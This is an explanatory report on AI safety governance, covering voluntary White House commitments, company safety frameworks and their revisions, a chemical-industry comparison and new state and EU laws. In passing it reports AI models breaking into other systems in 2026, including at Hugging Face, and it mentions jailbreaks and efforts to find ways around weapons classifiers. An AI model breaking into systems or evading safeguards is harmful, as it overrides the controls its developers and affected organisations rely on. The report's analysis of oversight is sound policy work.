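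The last four were meant to earn the public's trust. Companies would develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and images, and publicly report their models' abilities and limitations. They would also study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore have released a model as capable as GPT-4 with little or no testing and not broken its promise. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best model.

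### How the companies scored

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators based on the original wording and gave each company one point for every indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers independently scored every company and settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

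OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 52% according to the published abstract, but other versions of the paper, including the full text in the conference proceedings, give 53% or 54%. For some of the indicators, the table shows how many of the 16 companies earned the point.

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
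| Report what people should not use it for | 15 |
| Share safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Share safety information with the government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that also helped them sell their products. Every developer wants customers to know what its model can do, and most would have published this without being asked. Sharing information with governments brings in no customers and may reveal problems that the company would prefer to handle alone.

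Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect their models' weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those 11 hardly develop models, and Meta had less to protect because it openly released the weights of its main models, so a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean that a company left its weights unprotected.

The larger problem is that the study scored only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it received the same zero as a company with no security. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof, so a company that published none may still have kept its commitments.

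Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that public evidence was the right standard because the companies had made their promises publicly and said they supported transparency. They also thought it fairer to exclude leaks and news reports, since each company could then control its own score by deciding what to publish. Full disclosure about security could help thieves, but each of the three points for protecting model weights had been earned by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

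In other ways the scores are generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically earned the points for tracing AI-generated audio and images, which is partly why the average for that commitment was 92%. Without that commitment, the overall average would fall below half. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

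The commitments' vague wording made them hard to score. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6% of their decisions, and Wang and colleagues called the wording a core source of their disagreement. If two researchers who have studied the text can't agree on whether a company "empowers" its safety team, customers and journalists have little chance of catching a breach.

Vague wording also lets a company keep its promise while doing very little. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, told Transformer that a company could arguably meet the commitment on rewarding outsiders even if its program excluded many problems with its models. Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programs that excluded "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The commitments also did not specify how long red-teaming should take. The Transformer article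 cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into one week.

It is also unclear whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. The early group had slightly more time to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues think it more likely scored higher because its usual business practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. Nobody scored the companies before they signed, or scored similar companies that never signed, so even OpenAI's 83% doesn't show that it did anything because of its promise.

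Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a precise goal and what would count as meeting it, and that governments adapt them to each company's business. They also recommended that companies publicly report their progress, for example after six months. Anthropic already had a web page that listed its commitments next to what it had done about each. Such a page is still the company's own account, but it gives critics specific claims to dispute.

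### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI models and the resignations that followed, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new pledge at the White House. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed an earlier pledge in 2023, did not sign this one. The pledge has two names, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

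Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four points:

1. Each company establishes internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. It also ensures that its models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
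3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the pledge created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves, and he announced no penalties. According to Duball, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can take action against companies that deceive their customers.

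The September text set no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed on deadlines with a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse reported that the consequences of missing the dates were unknown.

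An auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to check a company against until the end of January. The auditor could help the company write those standards in the meantime, but would then be assessing its own work.

### Which promises are easier to check

The 2026 pledge is clearer than the 2023 commitments about what a company must set up and by when, but it is weaker on public disclosure, as the table shows.

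| Subject | 2023 commitments | 2026 pledge and its deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Outsiders red-team models, with no set amount or date | Hire an auditor by December 31, with no date for results |
| Safety staff | "Empower" trust and safety teams | Form a team to monitor model safety by December 31 |
| Oversight by the board | Not covered | Independent committee, which should aim to meet by January 31 |
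| Security | Protect unreleased weights and reward people who report flaws | Prevent models from breaking into other systems |
| Reporting | Tell the public about abilities, limits and safety tests | Internal teams and auditors report to the board committee |
| Bias, privacy and children | Study the risks and work to reduce them | Not among the four points |

In January 2027, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor, and a company without one will have clearly missed a deadline. Proving that a company had failed to "empower" anyone would have been much harder. In the inequality C < p × S, the new wording raises p, the chance that outsiders detect a complete failure to act.

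But it doesn't help them much to judge whether a company has done the work well. Suppose one company gives its auditor 20 people, full access to its training records and six months, and another pays for two people to spend two weeks reading its policies. Both would meet the December deadline. The auditors' findings go to the board, so customers might never learn the difference. Hiring an auditor is also cheap for companies of this size, but it could become expensive if the auditor finds a serious fault and fixing it would delay a model.

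### What supporters and critics think

Supporters mostly describe the pledge as a beginning. Zuckerberg called it "a start" that the whole industry could agree on, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei also called it "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, took this to mean that he considered the job done. On that reading, the six companies and the administration signed the same text even though the administration disagreed with at least one company about whether more should follow.

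In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*). Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability, regulation, and a change in the competition that leads companies to take risks whose consequences fall on everyone else. Pascal's objection is more fundamental because the companies could answer Wheeler by agreeing on a detailed scope for audits, but each would still have a reason to release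 its next model before its rivals do.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, pointed out that the pledge does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might accept a narrow task and write a favorable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai therefore wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, have their work reviewed by outsiders, and state in their reports what they left out. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the criticism still seems right because an auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to please it.

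### What happened in the chemical industry

The 2026 pledge is too new to have results, but the American chemical industry has a much longer record of self-regulation. In December 1984, gas leaking from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies faced public anger and the prospect of stricter laws. In 1988 their American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program begun in Canada, and made it a condition of membership. Members had to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, accidents and chemical transport. At first they assessed their own progress and were not required to have outside audits.

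King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to test whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They weighted chemicals by harmfulness and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members tended to pollute more than comparable companies that had not joined, and improved more slowly after the program began.

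King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to regulate itself without explicit penalties. A company that joined Responsible Care could benefit from the program's good name whether or not it cleaned up its plants. Companies with bad records also had the most to gain from joining, so differences between members and non-members may partly reflect which companies joined rather than the program's effect.

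Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* They tried to separate the effect of the program from the kind of company that joined it by using the characteristics of each company's other plants. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The estimate assumes that the characteristics of the other plants affected a plant's pollution only through the decision to join, which is difficult to test.

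In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists found a much better result for accidents. They estimated that Responsible Care reduced them by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants. The difference may be due to who gets hurt. An explosion can destroy a company's own plant and kill its staff, so managers have good reason to use advice on preventing one, while emissions mostly harm the neighbors. The program may have reduced accidents by giving companies useful information, while having little power to make them limit pollution.

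In the 2000s the association made independent certification compulsory. Both studies of emissions used data from before this change, so their results don't show that a certified program would fail. Evidence from ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is somewhat encouraging. The standard requires outside audits, and chemical companies could combine it with Responsible Care certification. *Covenants with Weak Swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. These facilities had chosen to seek certification, however, and companies may respond differently when their trade association requires it.

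### How far the comparison with AI holds

In both industries, an accident at one company can damage the reputation of all, so companies want the whole industry to look responsible, but each would prefer that its rivals bear the cost. Both industries also promised to regulate themselves when they had reason to fear new laws.

The results on accidents suggest which voluntary AI commitments are likely to work. Developers lose valuable property if someone steals their models' weights, and they face lawsuits and bad publicity if their models break into other companies' systems. They should therefore be fairly willing to improve controls against both. They have less reason to spend money preventing harms that fall on strangers and are hard to trace to a particular model, such as fraud or help with a crime.

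The White House pledge also has some advantages over early Responsible Care. It calls for outside auditors from the start, and with only six signatories, a breach by any one of them is easier to notice. The president witnessed the signing and can put pressure on a company that embarrasses him. But this pressure is unpredictable, since the Pentagon had earlier punished Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use.

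The comparison is weakest on measurement. A 1986 federal law requires American chemical plants to report their toxic releases. The companies compile these reports themselves, and the reports contain errors, but they gave researchers annual figures for both members and non-members. AI developers don't publish comparable figures, although some state laws now require them to report serious incidents. The worst AI accidents would also probably be rare, so several years without one might reflect luck as much as good controls. If the six signatories improved more slowly than other developers, as the member chemical companies did, outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

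## Companies' own safety frameworks and how they are revised

The six companies that signed the White House pledge in September 2026 still had to work out most of their internal controls themselves. Several had already described some of their controls in a safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and by September 2026 twelve developers had one.

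In a safety framework, a company promises what it will do if a plausible event occurs. For example, a company that promises stronger security for any model that could help someone make a biological weapon has to find out whether its model could do so.

### What a framework contains

A framework needs four parts to work. The first is a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving serious help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to make a chemical weapon. The second is a test that produces evidence about whether a model has that ability. The third is a required response, which is what the company must do if the model has the ability, such as blocking certain answers or guarding the model's weights more closely. Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough, which matters most when the results are unclear.

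Exact rules make a breach easy to recognize. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic had to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 it reported that its latest tests had been three days late. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. That failure is more serious than the delay, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

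Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Since October 2024, it has had to argue that a model is far enough from a capability threshold, using whatever evidence it considers best. The change is reasonable because tests written a year earlier may miss a new danger. But outsiders now have to judge Anthropic's argument, because they can no longer look up whether a model passed.

### One threshold from definition to decision

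One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. If AI greatly speeds up this research, any other dangerous ability could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out two ways to meet this threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automation caused much of the acceleration and that more will follow.

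Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these give

3 × 3 = 9

times as much effective computing power. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold gain in one year. Researchers who each got twice as much done would not necessarily reach that, since they might still have to wait for experiments to run.

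No single test can measure how much automation has sped up AI progress. Evaluators have to estimate how fast AI would have improved without automation, and separate its effect from that of more staff and computing power. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

In November, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

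After seeing extensive private data, METR published a second study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers can't retrace much of the reasoning behind them.

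On November 10, five days after METR's reports, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

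Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or to hold back a model. At this level, the company plans to complete ambitious security research, keep and analyze records of all its critical AI development, and test its models' behavior systematically. It also plans to find flaws in its safeguards more effectively than outside volunteers can, and to have an independent expert review its risk reports. Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard for the industry as a whole, in which each developer makes a strong case that nobody, including foreign governments and the developer's own chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that level of safety on its own.

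Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead with a model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve a decision only if a major reason for going ahead is that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, but the two executives can normally go ahead whatever the review finds.

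### When a framework has changed a release

The clearest case of a framework leading to added safeguards dates from May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy. It applied the ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

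OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Without definitive evidence, it treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the "High" level of biological ability in its framework and switched on extra safeguards.

These are real changes to products that many people use. The classifiers also use computing power and sometimes block a legitimate question from a biology student. But Anthropic describes these drawbacks as reasonable, and a company whose chatbot helped a terrorist would face lawsuits and new laws, so it might have built the classifiers even without the policy. The policy probably mainly affected timing. Because Anthropic had made the safeguards a condition of release, the engineers working on them could insist that the rest of the company wait.

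OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 is a stronger candidate for a case in which a framework held a company back, because it delayed the company's largest planned training run. OpenAI thought Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which the company's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release. But the break-in at Hugging Face might have been enough to cause the slowdown without the framework. The framework's role in the later delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is even less clear, since the reported cause was objections from OpenAI's researchers.

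Public targets can also lead to new safeguards without binding a company. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a list of such targets called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One target was to build an internal system that could find ways around its weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached this goal on October 6, almost three months early. Anthropic assessed its own work, and it would want good classifiers even without the target. Still, the deadline gave employees a date to point to if the work fell behind.

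None of these cases required a developer to give up a model permanently. Having to do so would be a much harder test, and companies have rewritten the parts of their frameworks that might have led to it.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This promise did not depend on what other companies did. In a 2025 version, Anthropic still said it would pause training if a model in progress became too capable for the company's current security.

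On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped this promise. One of its three main reasons was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended.

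Second, governments had moved slowly. Anthropic had hoped to coordinate safeguards with governments around the world by the time its models became very dangerous, but the US federal government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Third, some of the safeguards Anthropic might eventually need were beyond what any single company could achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND found that protecting a model's weights from the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

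Anthropic could have defined the highest safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the purpose of the policy. It also argued that a pause by one careful company might make the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

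In the new policy, Anthropic makes two narrower promises to delay, both for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good.

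Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless competitor. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are each about to finish a model of this kind, and one rival has skipped most of its safety tests. Anthropic may continue, because it has no clear lead and its rivals are not all safe. In the condition C < p × S, C is also highest in this situation because Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it paused, so its promise to delay covers only the situations in which a delay would cost it least.

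Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but any company can do that. The promise had mattered because it applied even when Anthropic would rather continue.

Most critics did not accept the explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

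Russell's charge seems too strong as a description of Anthropic's policy. The company must still publish why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Whether it broke its word is more debatable. The policy had always allowed revisions, and Anthropic announced this one before any pause was due. But people had joined the company, or bought from it, partly because of the promise, and they could reasonably have expected Anthropic to keep it despite the competition that many people already foresaw in 2023.

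The argument about careless rivals has some force, since one company's pause would not stop the others. But every developer can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic answers that governments or independent bodies should set the rules for everyone. Even on that view, the old promise had some value, because a company about to stop its own work would have had a strong reason to lobby for a law that stopped its rivals too.

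### What other developers promise if a rival is careless

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months before Anthropic. Since April 2025 it has been able to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and make sure the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are fairly strict, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

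Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision allowed it to decide whether to release a model partly by considering how much risk the model would add to the risk from competitors' models. In April 2026, Meta changed its rule for models with a high risk of contributing to a catastrophe from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta's change does not mention rivals, and the company still needs strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level.

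These clauses could reinforce one another. If one company released a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI could adjust its own safeguards and Google DeepMind could argue that its next model would add little extra risk. Each could then cite the other as justification. Anthropic's second promise could in principle have the opposite effect, because it requires Anthropic to match its rivals once they can all show that they are safe. But the promise doesn't apply if even one competitor publishes too little to prove its safety.

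### How openly companies weaken their frameworks

Companies often explain at length why they revised a framework without listing everything they changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much a reader would miss by relying on the company's account, such as a changelog or announcement. The study compared 12 pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and covered 710 commitments.

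Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose or what had to follow from a result. A change was announced if the company's account identified it and its direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or a specific group of commitments, but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Otherwise it was silent. This gives two rates:

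strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

If a hypothetical company makes 20 material changes, announces 6, partly announces 7 and omits 7, the strict rate is (7 + 7) / 20, or 70%, and the lenient rate is 7 / 20, or 35%. Someone who read only the changelog would fully understand 6 of the changes and have a hint of where to look for another 7.

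The actual figures were close to these. For the eight revisions that companies explained at all, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%. xAI made the other four revisions and published no explanation for any of them.

| Revision | Words in the company's account | Items listed | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
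| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 1,971 | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 291 | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer explanations did not reliably identify more of the changes. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 and left two-thirds of the changes at least partly unidentified, while Google DeepMind wrote 358 words and left a smaller share. Companies that listed more separate items tended to have lower strict rates, though eight revisions are too few to establish this.

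Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's latest framework. It is unclear from these counts whether the additions made up for the losses.

Companies also failed to fully announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. On the lenient test, which counts only changes left out altogether, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies therefore omitted weakenings about as often as strengthenings, but were more likely to be vague about weakenings.

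Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research became vaguer when the company revised it. The earlier version described progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version omits the figure and the dates and compares progress only with "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models, but it replaced this promise with a clause that leaves outside testing to its discretion. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentions the change. xAI had promised to deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026, xAI replaced this fairly lenient limit with a general standard of acceptable risk.

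The study has important limits. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and Zhu, who had written the rules and knew the hypothesis, settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. When two other Claude models recoded a sample, they agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but not well enough on which ones companies had announced. The lenient rate fell from 53% before Zhu reexamined the disputed cases to 30% at the end, so it depends heavily on how a coder distinguishes a vague mention from silence. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

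The rates also depend on the unit of counting. When Zhu grouped the changes by section of the document, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The study also can't show why a company left a change out of its changelog. Changelog writers may describe the new features they worked on and forget the sentences they deleted.

Anthropic has the best practice in the study. It is the only developer that publishes redlines, marked-up copies that show every change in wording, and it did so for five of its eight revisions. Zhu found that the redline for version 3.1 showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries fully identified only three. But Anthropic published no redline for version 3.0, its largest revision. Its long account of that version did not mention that the company had dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

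A redline doesn't show which edits matter, and for a complete rewrite it might consist mostly of crossed-out pages. Zhu therefore wants developers to list every material change and its direction. California and the European Union already require some explanation of revisions, but not a complete list. The main drawback for a company would be that it could no longer weaken a promise unnoticed. Preparing the list would take little work, since the company's staff have to read the old text to write the new one.

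### The AI Safety Index

Zhu measured how companies change their promises, but not how good those promises are. Judging that depends more on expert opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded nine companies from the United States, China and France on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence gathered up to June 3.

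Seven reviewers gave each company a grade from A to F in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic earned the highest overall grade, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. No company did better than a C− in existential safety, which concerns plans for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe for all humanity.

Many of the criticisms concern what the frameworks lack. At xAI, nothing linked crossing a threshold to the decision to release a model. OpenAI's leaders could overrule their safety advisory group, and it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had yet to publish a full framework. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn promises to pause, and it urged Anthropic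 to reverse its February revision.

The publisher campaigns on the dangers of AI and has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Several of the reviewers also have strong public views, including Russell and Sneha Revanur, who founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. This doesn't make them wrong, but a panel that thinks AI companies should slow down will probably give lower grades than one that thinks the risks are modest.

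The grades also depend more on judgment than the scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts the facts a company has disclosed. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether an average of C means that nearly every reviewer gave a company a C, or that some gave it a B and others a D. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades, because a harsh reviewer lowers every company's grade.

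A high rank may also be weak evidence that a company is safe enough. Mowshowitz (2026) made this point about Anthropic three months later in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that a company can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment". The ranking can help customers choose between chatbots, but legislators deciding whether to regulate need to know whether even the best company falls short.

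The institute most often advised the leading companies to make their thresholds measurable. Numerical limits would help outsiders recognize a breach, as Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 showed. But Anthropic found that nobody could measure some dangerous abilities reliably, and a precise threshold is of little use without a reliable test. Companies could more easily set numerical limits for their own conduct, such as giving outside testers at least six weeks with each new model before release.

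## Legal duties and independent checks

Since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for failing to follow its own safety framework. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union can impose much larger fines. These rules turn several voluntary practices into legal duties. Some make a breach more likely to be detected, and others make it more expensive for the company.

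### Four sets of rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws share a core template.

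The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies that sell general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice spells out how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, but a company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are on the list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties covered by the other chapters. Meta is not on the list and has to do so for all of the duties.

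The table compares the rules for large developers in the California statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Illinois Senate passed. The European column covers the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and the AI Act's penalties.

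| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies publish | Safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
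| Who checks | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and a new office in the financial regulator | Independent auditor every year, attorney general and emergency agency | The Commission's AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
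| When it applies | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2, 2025, and fines from August 2, 2026 |

The American laws make more information public than the European Code does, but the Code gives the regulator more. A company in California must publish the framework itself. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. A signatory of the European Code gives the AI Office its full framework within five business days of confirming it, and normally an unredacted report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. European customers may see only a summary of the framework or the report.

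### How voluntary practice became law

California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They added that not all developers were reporting enough or consistently. New York's legislators used nearly the same words. The required contents also follow what companies were already doing. A framework has to cover thresholds for dangerous abilities, the safeguards that apply when a model reaches them, the use of outside testers and the protection of model weights. A developer can meet the duty to report on a new model by putting the information in the model's system card.

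This is good evidence that voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass. Legislators could point to documents that several companies had already written, so it was hard for the others to argue that the task was impossible. But the laws have the same weakness as those documents, because each company still chooses its own thresholds.

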